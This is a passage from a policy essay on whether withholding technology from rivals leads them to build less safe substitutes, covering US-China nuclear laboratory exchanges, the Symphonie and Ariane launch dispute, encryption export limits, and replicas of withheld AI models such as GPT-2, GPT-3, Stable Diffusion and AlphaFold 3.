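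Four cases cannot separate the effect of contact from that of political goodwill, because Washington allowed more contact when relations were good. Russia's poverty in the 1990s also gave Washington an unusually strong reason to worry about Russian weapons. Exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories show in more detail how contact develops and what happens when it stops.

### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

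In the 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to help China build a bomb, but the two governments fell out and the help ended. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Hecker thinks the programme would probably have been less successful if it had kept relying on Soviet help. This gives the first link limited support. The split made China more independent, but China already wanted the bomb before the help ended, and Soviet assistance had given it a start.

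China's contacts with American laboratories began with basic physics. A delegation visited Los Alamos in July 1978, and others came to study solar energy, reactor safety and the tracking of nuclear material. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site and brought back a request for help with permissive action links. The Department of Energy refused, saying the NPT did not allow it. That reading was debatable, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them and counts China among the five states that have them. Hecker reports a suspicion among Los Alamos staff that Russia had helped China with these locks by 1994.

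Civil cooperation went further. American laboratories began training Chinese specialists in safeguards in 1984, and by July 1994 five had completed long visits. They later formed the core of China's safeguards system.

Hecker visited Chinese nuclear sites in 1994, while directing Los Alamos. Safety and security practices at a civil institute in Beijing were lax or non-existent. At the weapons laboratory in Mianyang, in south-west China, Hecker's team saw nothing to contradict their hosts' claim of a good safety record. The weapons themselves seemed less safe, because the warheads apparently were not one-point safe and did not use insensitive explosives. From their conversations, the Americans concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on reliability and relied on careful handling to prevent accidents.

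Hecker attributes the weaknesses at Chinese facilities partly to years of international isolation. This is some of the best evidence for the second link, but it comes from a participant who favoured cooperation, and the weaknesses may also reflect that China was much poorer than the United States. China later dealt with one of the weaknesses itself, claiming to have shown in its last announced test, in July 1996, that insensitive explosives worked in its weapons.

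The two countries approved a formal exchange programme between their laboratories in 1994. Hecker had recommended starting with basic science to build trust, and had also proposed work on warhead safety. The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Its main achievement was a joint demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of a system for protecting and tracking nuclear material. In the process, Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers, whom it would have needed for any work on warhead safety.

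The exchanges ended in 1999, after a US House committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads. American officials and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the American laboratories for several years. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying and that these had probably sped up its work, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel advised keeping scientific contacts because they might improve safety.

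Attempts to restart the programme failed because the two governments could not agree on how to describe their past cooperation. In 2004 the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research asked for an official letter stating that it had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American weapons agency, could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Civil cooperation resumed without the weapons laboratories. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities.

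China's weapons laboratories also worked with Russia's. That cooperation began in the early 1990s and was still going in 2020, so the American withdrawal did not cause it. According to Hecker, it dealt mainly with weapons-relevant science and much less with safety and security. When the Americans left, Chinese weapons scientists still had a foreign partner, but they had lost the one that emphasized safety most.

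China's civil nuclear sector kept working with foreigners while its weapons sector largely lost its American contacts, but outsiders cannot compare the safety of the two well. Hecker credits American cooperation with helping China develop a modern civil nuclear regulator. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds research on AI, that China often leads the world in measures of safety in nuclear power and civil aviation. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, however, says that Chinese officials have put the growth of nuclear power ahead of safety and that regulators have not kept up. Both accounts could be true, since a country can have a good safety record so far even if its regulator is overstretched. Hecker believes that some of the civil improvements reached the weapons sector through Chinese colleagues, but American scientists can no longer check this themselves.

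Official American cooperation with China on nuclear security has since broken down more widely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says strategic competition has derailed it, although experts from both countries held unofficial talks near Beijing in July 2026.

### The case against sharing safety methods

Helping a state with nuclear weapons that it built in defiance of others may look like a reward. The United States had this reason to refuse to help Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT. Safety devices can also change how a country uses its weapons. A government that fears accidents may store its warheads apart from its missiles, but with reliable locks it may send assembled weapons to more places and keep them ready to fire. The United States put its early locks on weapons stationed in Europe, where they made a risky deployment easier to justify.

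Ding's comparison partly answers the objection. Washington could have raised the same worries about Moscow, which had a far larger arsenal, but it shared information anyway, so the worries alone cannot explain the refusals. Withholding a lock also does not remove a weapon a country already has. But the comparison is better at explaining why the United States made its choices than at showing what happened to the risk afterwards. A full answer would require evidence on whether American help led Soviet or Russian commanders to deploy their weapons more boldly.

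Safety exchanges can also transfer knowledge that has little to do with safety. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories trained people and tied experiments to computer models than in particular secrets. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories along similar lines and founded a graduate school inside the weapons programme. Hecker presents this as evidence against the belief that China succeeded mainly by stealing, but it also means that tacit knowledge passed between engineers can strengthen a rival for decades. A government that allows contact for the sake of safety has to accept that some of this knowledge will be passed on.

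### What rivals could share about AI safety

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the Soviet locks as a precedent for making a competitor's AI safer. It warns that technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that risk-management protocols or incident reporting may be safer subjects.

Bucknall and colleagues considered whether cooperation on a topic could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm. The first danger is real because some safety techniques also improve performance. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

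Bucknall and colleagues judged two topics relatively easy to share. One is verification, meaning methods of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. These methods need not improve anyone's models, but inspectors could learn about a data centre's security. A partner could also hide a flaw in the tools that let it pretend to comply, much as Pakistan feared a hidden switch. The researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. The other topic is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights. These mostly record what both sides already know, and the two sides can agree on them without access to each other's systems.

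Cooperating on shared infrastructure and joint model testing is harder. A partner could use shared computers to train dangerous systems, and tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons may involve secrets that have little to do with AI. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out either.

They ranked the topics by risk and left the benefits for later work, but the topics that are easiest to share may also be the least useful. A written protocol is easy to share because it contains little tacit knowledge, so it may be least helpful to a developer that lacks practical experience, as the engineers at Windscale did.

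American and Chinese AI researchers still have some of the contact that the two countries' weapons scientists lost. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it has stayed ahead since, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author. These collaborations are mainly academic, while competing companies hold much of the practical knowledge about making frontier models safe.

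## American refusals to launch satellites and export encryption

Only governments buy nuclear weapons, and they keep most evidence about their safety secret. Rockets and encryption software also matter to armies and spies, but they have commercial customers who can compare suppliers. The United States restricted what foreigners could buy in both industries, and foreign companies later competed with American ones.

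### The condition on Symphonie

In the 1960s American companies dominated satellite communications, partly through Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a single commercial network for the world. Members' votes depended on their investment. The American member, the company Comsat, started with 61 per cent of the votes, compared with 30 per cent for all the European countries combined, so it could block any decision. In the early 1970s Americans supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital, and Intelsat spent 92 per cent of its money in the United States.

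American policy protected this position. In September 1965, President Johnson approved a directive against giving foreigners any help that would significantly encourage them to develop their own communications satellites. NASA still launched European scientific satellites free or at low cost.

France and West Germany were planning a pair of communications satellites called Symphonie. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes the original design as a competitor for Intelsat. In 1968 the programme's directors asked NASA for a launch. That October, NASA offered to provide one for a fee if both sides agreed that the project was experimental, and asked the Europeans to follow Intelsat's rules in any later regular service. The directors took this as a refusal to launch commercial satellites. They chose the European rocket Europa, although it was more expensive and less certain to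 work.

Europa never put a satellite into orbit. Its last launch failed in November 1971, and European governments cancelled the rocket in April 1973. Symphonie's directors then approached both superpowers. The Soviet Union could not launch Symphonie before 1976, which was too late, so in June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American terms, confirming that the satellites were experimental and promising to abide by Intelsat's decisions if that changed. American rockets launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. The United States thus sold the launches but restricted how the customers could use the satellites.

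### How the condition affected the decision to build Ariane

Europe signed that contract after ministers from ten countries had approved another rocket, Ariane, on 31 July 1973. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, attributes the programme to the condition on Symphonie. Because the contract came later, the influence must have come from NASA's reply in 1968 and the years of negotiation that followed.

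As part of those negotiations, NASA's head, Thomas Paine, invited the Europeans in October 1969 to help develop the space shuttle and a space station, hoping that they would abandon their own rocket. The Americans wanted Europe to pay at least 10 per cent of the shuttle's development costs, or about $1 billion over ten years. The Europeans expected to spend roughly that much on a launcher and could not afford both, so they asked for guaranteed American launches in return.

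The Europeans took a State Department letter of October 1970 to mean that the United States would launch a satellite unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members opposed it. Four months later, a second letter required two-thirds to vote in favour. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the change. In September 1971 the United States dropped European participation in the shuttle as a condition for launches but kept the stricter voting rule.

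The voting terms had become much worse within four months, before Europe had given up anything. As in Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that doubts the leader's offer will last has little reason to stop competing.

The American position also weakened the main argument against a European rocket, its cost. Late in 1971 the European space research organisation adopted a rule that members should prefer a European launcher only if it cost at most 25 per cent more than a foreign one. The limit no longer applied if the United States refused to launch a satellite. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, thought Ariane would never have won approval if the Americans had sold the Symphonie launches without special conditions.

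European governments had other motives. They worried about a "technology gap" with the United States, and France under Charles de Gaulle wanted independence from the United States in military and economic policy as well as in space. They also saw a market in communications satellites, which *Europeanization of Space* (Venditti, 2019) treats as the rationale for an independent launcher. Europe had begun developing Europa before the United States imposed any restrictions, partly because Britain wanted a civilian use for a missile it was already building.

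By 1973, however, that effort had failed, and only France and Belgium had supported a European launcher throughout. Britain thought relying on the Americans would be cheaper, and West Germany had lost interest after Europa's last failure. Ministers were still bargaining in the final days over the package deal that gave France its rocket, West Germany the lead on Spacelab (a laboratory for the shuttle), and Britain a satellite for maritime communications.

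The decision was so close that the American condition could well have changed the outcome. The case for the first link is therefore stronger here than for Britain's atomic bomb, which ministers wanted whatever the Americans did. But the condition revived a struggling programme rather than starting a new one.

### Ariane's customers and its reliability

European governments launched too few satellites to keep a rocket in regular production. In Via Satellite, the official who proposed the company that became Arianespace recalls that it had to find customers worldwide. Its rocket won its first order from Intelsat in 1977. Intelsat, which the American condition had protected from competition, thus helped establish a competitor to American rockets.

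By the mid-1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market, partly because of European skill and partly because of an American mistake. The United States had planned to launch most of its satellites on the shuttle, but after the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the government largely withdrew the shuttle from commercial work.

In March 1984, NZPA-AP's *Shuttle ‘unfair’ to Europeans* reported that Ariane had succeeded in six of its eight missions. The American alternative did not look much safer to a customer, because two satellites that Challenger had carried into space had been lost less than a month earlier. A later version, Ariane 4, did better, with 3 failures in 116 launches between 1988 and 2003. The American Delta II, which flew from 1989 to 2018, had one failure and one partial failure in 155 launches. This is slightly better than Ariane 4's record, but with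 so few failures the difference could easily be chance.

These figures measure whether a satellite reached its orbit, which matters most to its owner and insurer. They are a poor measure of the danger to people under the rocket's path. Governments had a separate reason to control that danger, since a 1972 treaty makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was negligent.

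### Why 40-bit keys were weak

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each bit added to its length doubles how many keys are possible. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker who tries them in turn will on average find the right one after trying about half of them.

In the mid-1990s the United States generally limited the encryption in exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) calculates how long attackers with different budgets would need to find a 40-bit key, or a 56-bit key of the US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES). Companies could export DES for certain uses, such as financial transactions.

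| Attacker's equipment | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of off-the-shelf chips | 12 minutes | 1.5 years |
| $300,000 of off-the-shelf chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

A $400 circuit board could find a 40-bit key in about five hours, and two French graduate students had recently found one in a few days at no cost, using idle computers at their school. Blaze and colleagues concluded that 40-bit keys offered "virtually no protection" and recommended at least 90 bits for new systems. Searching through 90-bit keys takes about a quadrillion times as much work as searching through 40-bit keys, but encrypting with the longer key takes little more computing.

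According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, hired the cryptographers to make these estimates. Software companies had an interest in the result because they wanted to export stronger products, but the calculations are simple enough for others to check.

The government limited encryption exports so that it could read foreign messages. Officials argued that terrorists and drug smugglers would use strong encryption to hide their plans. From 1996, the government allowed companies to export encryption of any strength if it included key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the key with legal permission.

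### Foreign encryption and the end of the limits

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey for George Washington University, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the foreign products used algorithms stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, with good and bad examples of both.

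The German company Brokat shows how the limits could help a competitor. It sold internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had grown in four years from almost nothing to 250 employees and half the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, but customers who came for the encryption bought other products too.

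The survey is weaker evidence that the limits caused the growth. Demand for encryption was rising everywhere as more people used the internet, and Hoffman and colleagues did not separate this from the effect of regulation, leaving that to later research. They found most of the new products by searching the web, so some of the increase came from finding products that already existed. They also received funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the limits. American companies remained strong, and the 1997 survey had counted 963 American products, more than all the foreign ones combined.

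The cost of building an alternative, *F* in the illustrative decision rule for whether to build, was also very low. Researchers had published several strong algorithms, so a foreign company needed programmers but no laboratory or large stock of machines. Frontier AI is much more expensive to develop, so the rapid growth of foreign encryption is a poor guide to how many countries would train their own frontier models.

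After easing the rules for banks and some other industries, the government lifted most of the limits in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export products with keys of any length to private customers after a technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could publish open-source encryption code without a review if they notified the government. The government kept its restrictions on seven countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. That October, it removed the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

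Officials defended the limits in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), arguing that foreign development was concentrated in countries that shared American security concerns and that major allies had their own export controls. They may have been right that the limits kept some strong products from hostile buyers, but the report does not measure how often this happened. It acknowledges that people could transfer encryption software over the internet, which made some exports hard to detect.

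### The weak ciphers that stayed in use

The clearest security harm came from the weakened American products. To comply with the export rules, developers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into the software that protects web connections. Many servers kept these options after 2000 to stay compatible with old software. In 2015, two groups of researchers showed that attackers could exploit the weak options, in attacks called FREAK and Logjam.

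Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers vulnerable to the FREAK attack. When researchers disclosed it on 3 March, 26.3 per cent of all secure web servers were vulnerable, as were 36.7 per cent of those with certificates that browsers trusted and 9.6 per cent of the million most popular domains. Administrators responded quickly at first, and the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates later fell to 6.5 per cent.

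Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) disclosed Logjam that May. It affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular domains, 3.4 per cent of sites with trusted certificates, and 14.8 per cent of mail servers that used one common method of encryption. These are the shares that attackers could have exploited, and nobody knows how many servers they did exploit.

The weakness also affected American websites. In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green listed vulnerable government sites, including those of the White House, the tax authority and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The FBI's page for reporting tips was vulnerable too. A week after the disclosure, the websites of the US Senate and the University of Michigan still accepted export-grade encryption.

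Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that the weak keys behind Logjam were originally meant to be short enough that only the NSA could break them. After two decades of better computers and methods, many others could too. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that the export limits might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general software products.

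This harm arose because Americans and foreigners used the same software and had to communicate with each other, so it would have occurred even if no foreign company had built its own encryption. A similar problem could arise if a government denied foreigners an AI model that finds software flaws, since Americans also depend on software that foreigners maintain. Including those maintainers among the partners given access would avoid much of the problem.

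### What customers wanted

Neither case gives good evidence that excluded developers had lower standards. Satellite owners could compare launch records, and a failed launch could destroy their satellite. Buyers of encryption wanted their data to stay private, so an unreliable product was of little use to them. A foreign company that neglected quality risked losing the customers it had just won from American companies.

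Encryption was harder for customers to judge than rockets. The 1996 government study found that customers had no way to tell how strong a product really was, and that they sometimes chose a foreign one because of its label, even if it was less secure than advertised. Experts could check some of this for them by testing published algorithms and agreeing on standards. Despite the export limits, cryptographers from many countries contributed to the standard that succeeded DES, and in 2000 the US government chose a Belgian design for it. Foreign developers could therefore compete with American products while belonging to the same technical institutions.

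AI customers also want some kinds of safety, such as accurate answers and protection for their own data. But many AI safeguards protect people who are not customers. Refusing to help with a cyberattack protects the intended victims, while the attacker would prefer a model that complies. Other customers may not care. Competition alone therefore gives an independent AI developer less reason to match the leader's safeguards than it gave Ariane to match American reliability.

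Key recovery is a closer comparison because the government wanted it to protect the public from criminals, not to protect the buyer. Customers disliked it. The advisory committee reported that foreign governments and security companies often told buyers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. This false claim made American products harder to sell. Foreign companies could offer strong encryption without key recovery, and those products were less safe by the US government's standard.

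Key recovery was an extreme case, though, because it exposed every buyer's secrets to a government that many buyers did not trust. An AI safeguard that refuses only dangerous requests barely affects most customers, so a foreign developer would gain fewer customers by leaving it out.

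## Withheld AI models and their replicas, 2019 to 2024

Many of the people who first copied withheld AI models were students, volunteers and academics, mostly in the United States and Europe, who wanted to study or build on models that a company had not released. They had no product to sell, unlike the foreign rocket and encryption companies that built alternatives to American products. No government had denied them access, so rivalry between states does not explain what they did.

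### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cited concern about malicious use as the reason. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explained that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits.

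A determined student could have copied the full model. The methods were already in the scientific literature, and the training text came from the public web. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained a copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, and Google had donated computing he valued at about $43,000.

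Leahy's motive is unusually direct evidence for the first link. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had surrounded GPT-2 with mystique, and that if "you make something off limits, you make it more enticing." OpenAI staff then described to him how propagandists might use the model, but he still leaned towards publishing his copy. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of superintelligent AI, changed his mind. The researcher argued that GPT-2 itself could do little harm, but that the field needed a norm of letting cautious developers take their time. Leahy kept his copy private, and it turned out to be much weaker than the original.

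Two graduate students at Brown University released a replica of GPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted others to be able to build on the model, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They put the cost of training at about $50,000. According to Shevlane, they used donated computing worth about $500,000 to train ten versions, and the first was the best.

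Google had donated this computing power too, and helped teams at the University of Washington and the software company Salesforce train similar models. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish papers showing what its chips could do. Its competitor NVIDIA published code for training even larger models on its own chips. OpenAI's secrecy gave the students a reason to copy GPT-2, but competition between chip suppliers made copying it affordable.

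OpenAI's caution also influenced other developers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the risk was exaggerated. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter summary of OpenAI's August report, says OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, some of which had also chosen a staged release. Shevlane estimates that the policy delayed malicious users by four to seven months.

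GPT-2's only real safeguard was the delay, so a copy was less safe than the original only because it arrived early. By August, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the released versions. In November, OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan even though others had released larger models, but one employee admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision to publish.

The students' dataset outlasted their model, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports almost 500,000 downloads a month. Willison (2024) described how anyone could retrain the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. He also quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, looked back on the GPT-2 episode and warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

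### GPT-3 and the people who wanted its weights

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through an API, which let it prohibit some uses and require human oversight of others. Shevlane calls this strategy a "compute moat", because OpenAI could set the terms only while few others could afford to train such a model. One OpenAI employee thought the moat would last a year at best.

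In July 2020 Leahy and two others founded EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers, to make a public copy of GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, who did not want the dangers of such models "hidden behind closed doors". Biderman, one of the group's leaders, told the US Senate that the founders felt withholding GPT-3 had stifled research on its limitations and biases.

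Many also thought that copying GPT-3 would make AI safer. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that researchers need the weights of large models to study how they work, and should do this research before such models become truly dangerous. Leahy told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that he wanted academics with few resources to be able to do this work, not only companies. The API worked for most customers but was closer to a ban for these researchers, since it did not let them inspect the weights.

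EleutherAI published models with 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. The group never built a model as large as GPT-3. Google's donated chips were not enough, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner moving into cloud computing, then offered hardware in return for help testing it. A global chip shortage delayed delivery of the hardware.

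In May 2022 Meta produced OPT-175B, a deliberate replica of GPT-3, using 992 advanced NVIDIA chips. By an outside estimate, the final training run cost about $1.7 million, down from about $12 million for GPT-3, largely because chips had improved. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that they undertook the project partly because restricted access had limited researchers' ability to study bias, toxicity and other problems.

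A third group, BigScience, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022. Hugging Face and French researchers had started the project, and more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for it. Training took about three and a half months on a French public supercomputer. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) complained in *BLOOM* that companies often kept large models from the public, that most researchers could not afford to train one, and that most existing models worked mainly in English. BLOOM covered 46 human languages. Publishing GPT-3's weights would have met the first complaint but done little about the focus on English.

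Restricted access mattered less to companies that wanted their own products or research programmes. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts 23 months from GPT-3's publication to OPT-175B, but only seven to Gopher, a better model that DeepMind built and kept private. DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, though GPT-3's success encouraged the work. EleutherAI argued that publishing the GPT-3 paper did more than 99 per cent of the damage, because it showed others that simply building a larger model would work.

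If that is right, OpenAI's announcement did more to spread the capability than its refusal to share the weights did. The refusal still influenced which groups built which models. If OpenAI had released the weights, EleutherAI's volunteers would have had little reason to copy the model, and Meta would not have had its stated reason for building an exact replica. In the earlier notation, *p₁ − p₀* was large for the volunteers and probably close to zero for DeepMind.

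### How careful the GPT-3 replicators were

Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to approved researchers, under a licence that banned commercial use. Zhang and colleagues considered the technology premature for commercial deployment. They also published a logbook of the training run that recorded its failures and improvised fixes, and so were more open about development than OpenAI had been.

OPT produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, and it scored 69.5 per cent against GPT-3's 67.2 on a test of preference for stereotyped sentences, where lower is better. Zhang and colleagues attributed this partly to unmoderated social media posts in the training data. They knew of ways to reduce the problem but did not apply them, because their primary goal was to replicate GPT-3. This gives some support to the second link, since they left out a precaution in order to copy a withheld model. But the version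 of GPT-3 in the API may have had controls that the original lacked, which would make the comparison unfair to OPT.

A model card reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023) describes all of BLOOM's contributors as volunteers or people who had their employer's agreement. It also names the model's licence, which contained 13 restrictions on use. These restrictions also applied to anyone who adapted BLOOM or trained another model on its outputs. They gave BigScience legal grounds to object to misuse but no way to detect it.

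EleutherAI worried more than the others about extreme risks. Phang and colleagues say that it worked from the beginning on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and that groups such as BigScience paid alignment little attention. They were describing their own organisation, but its published research and reading groups support the point. EleutherAI also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

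EleutherAI had good intentions, but it could not control what others did with its weights. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that criminals were selling WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails, which its seller said was based on EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model. OpenAI could have cut off a customer like that. But by then criminals could also have used other open models, so it is hard to say how much fraud depended on EleutherAI's.

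These models are now mainly of historical interest. Meta moved on to Llama in 2023, and much smaller models now outperform BLOOM. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023 and has 15 staff. It now develops safeguards for open-weight models that are meant to survive further training by users. Its own early releases lacked such safeguards. Leahy went on to lead Conjecture, an AI safety company, and to campaign for limits on advanced AI.

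### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made images from written descriptions, and put most prospective users on a waiting list. On 22 August the London start-up Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which did much the same and ran on a good home computer. Within five months, a model with strict controls had an open rival with weaker ones. Of the AI cases, this one seems at first to best fit the claim that restricting access leads others to build their own models with weaker safety norms.

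The dates weaken the case that DALL-E 2's waiting list led to Stable Diffusion, because Stable Diffusion's method and training data were both published before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Researchers at LMU Munich and the New York company Runway published the method in December 2021, four months before the announcement. They wanted to make image generation possible with less computing. The training data came from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images that LAION, a German non-profit, published a few days before the announcement.

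OpenAI's restrictions may have led others to build Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. In January 2021 OpenAI described the first DALL-E without releasing the full model, and released CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, without its training data. LAION's founders set out to create an open equivalent of that data. Stability AI's head, Emad Mostaque, also presented open release as an answer to control of AI by a few companies. The restrictions therefore helped to motivate part of the project, but the Munich researchers were already working on the method, and Stability AI wanted a business. Mostaque estimated the model's computing cost at about $600,000.

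OpenAI had removed many violent and sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data. It also blocked certain prompts, restricted images of real people's faces and monitored what users made. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibited harmful uses, and its standard software included a filter that blanked out sexual images. Users could disable the filter by changing a line or two of code. Researchers at ETH Zurich reverse-engineered the filter and found that it did not check for violence or gore.

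Stability AI later tried to build a safeguard into Stable Diffusion by removing most sexual images from the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. Many users disliked the results and kept using version 1.5, which Runway had released a month earlier. Stability AI could not take back the copies people had already downloaded.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, examined a single dark-web forum in 2023 and found nearly 3,000 AI-generated images that broke British law. Offenders there discussed using open models, which they could run without supervision and train further on pictures of particular children.

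In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 suspected abuse images among those linked in the training dataset LAION-5B. Thiel had compared the dataset's links with databases of known abuse images and used software to look for similar ones. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of the images. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, and Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face the same month, but copies remain in circulation.

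Thiel found a few thousand links to suspected child sexual abuse images among the billions of links in LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion may not have learned to make such images from them, because a model can also combine what it has learned from adult pornography and from innocent pictures of children. LAION's checks were still inadequate, since it could have matched its data against known images before publication. Thiel was able to find the problem because LAION had published the dataset. OpenAI's data may have been cleaner, but outsiders could not examine it.

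Stable Diffusion's safeguards were clearly weaker than DALL-E 2's. The decision to publish its weights explains the difference better than the decision to build it, and lack of access to OpenAI's model is a poor explanation. Midjourney, another small company with no access to OpenAI's weights, also built its own image generator, which it opened to the public in July 2022. But it retained control over its users by keeping the model on its own servers, and it blocked some prompts.

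Stable Diffusion may also have affected the leader, OpenAI, as race models would suggest. OpenAI removed DALL-E 2's waiting list in September 2022, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's open release. It credited improvements to its safety systems, and it had been admitting people faster since July, but a free competitor made a waiting list harder to keep. OpenAI has since replaced DALL-E 2 with newer models. Stability AI ran into financial trouble, and Mostaque resigned in 2024. Several of Stable Diffusion's creators founded Black Forest Labs, which publishes the weights of some models and withholds others.

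### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, Google DeepMind withheld a more specialised model, AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. Nature published the paper without the code, although its policy normally requires authors to share it. Scientists could use the model through a free website, but the site limited daily predictions, accepted only certain small molecules and banned commercial use. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, was using the model to develop drugs.

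Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use in six months, and it did so on 11 November. It gave the weights only to academics who applied for them, and still banned commercial use.

Other groups built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 without waiting for DeepMind to release its code. Chai Discovery, an American start-up with money from OpenAI, released Chai-1 on 9 September 2024. The Chinese company ByteDance had released Protenix by early November, and a team at MIT released Boltz-1 on 17 November. The MIT team must have done most of its work before DeepMind's code appeared. All three groups could draw on DeepMind's paper, which described the method in detail, and on public databases of protein structures.

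The closure gave Boltz-1's creators and Chai Discovery a commercial opportunity as much as a grievance. The promised release would have satisfied academics who only wanted to run the model, but it offered nothing to drug companies. Boltz-1's creators stressed that their model was free for commercial use, and Chai Discovery had a business to build in any case.

DeepMind gave more access to its previous model, AlphaFold 2, publishing the code and weights in July 2021, but academics led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University still built a replica, OpenFold. DeepMind had left out the training code and had at first barred commercial use of the weights. Even full access might not have stopped people who wanted to learn how to train such models from building their own.

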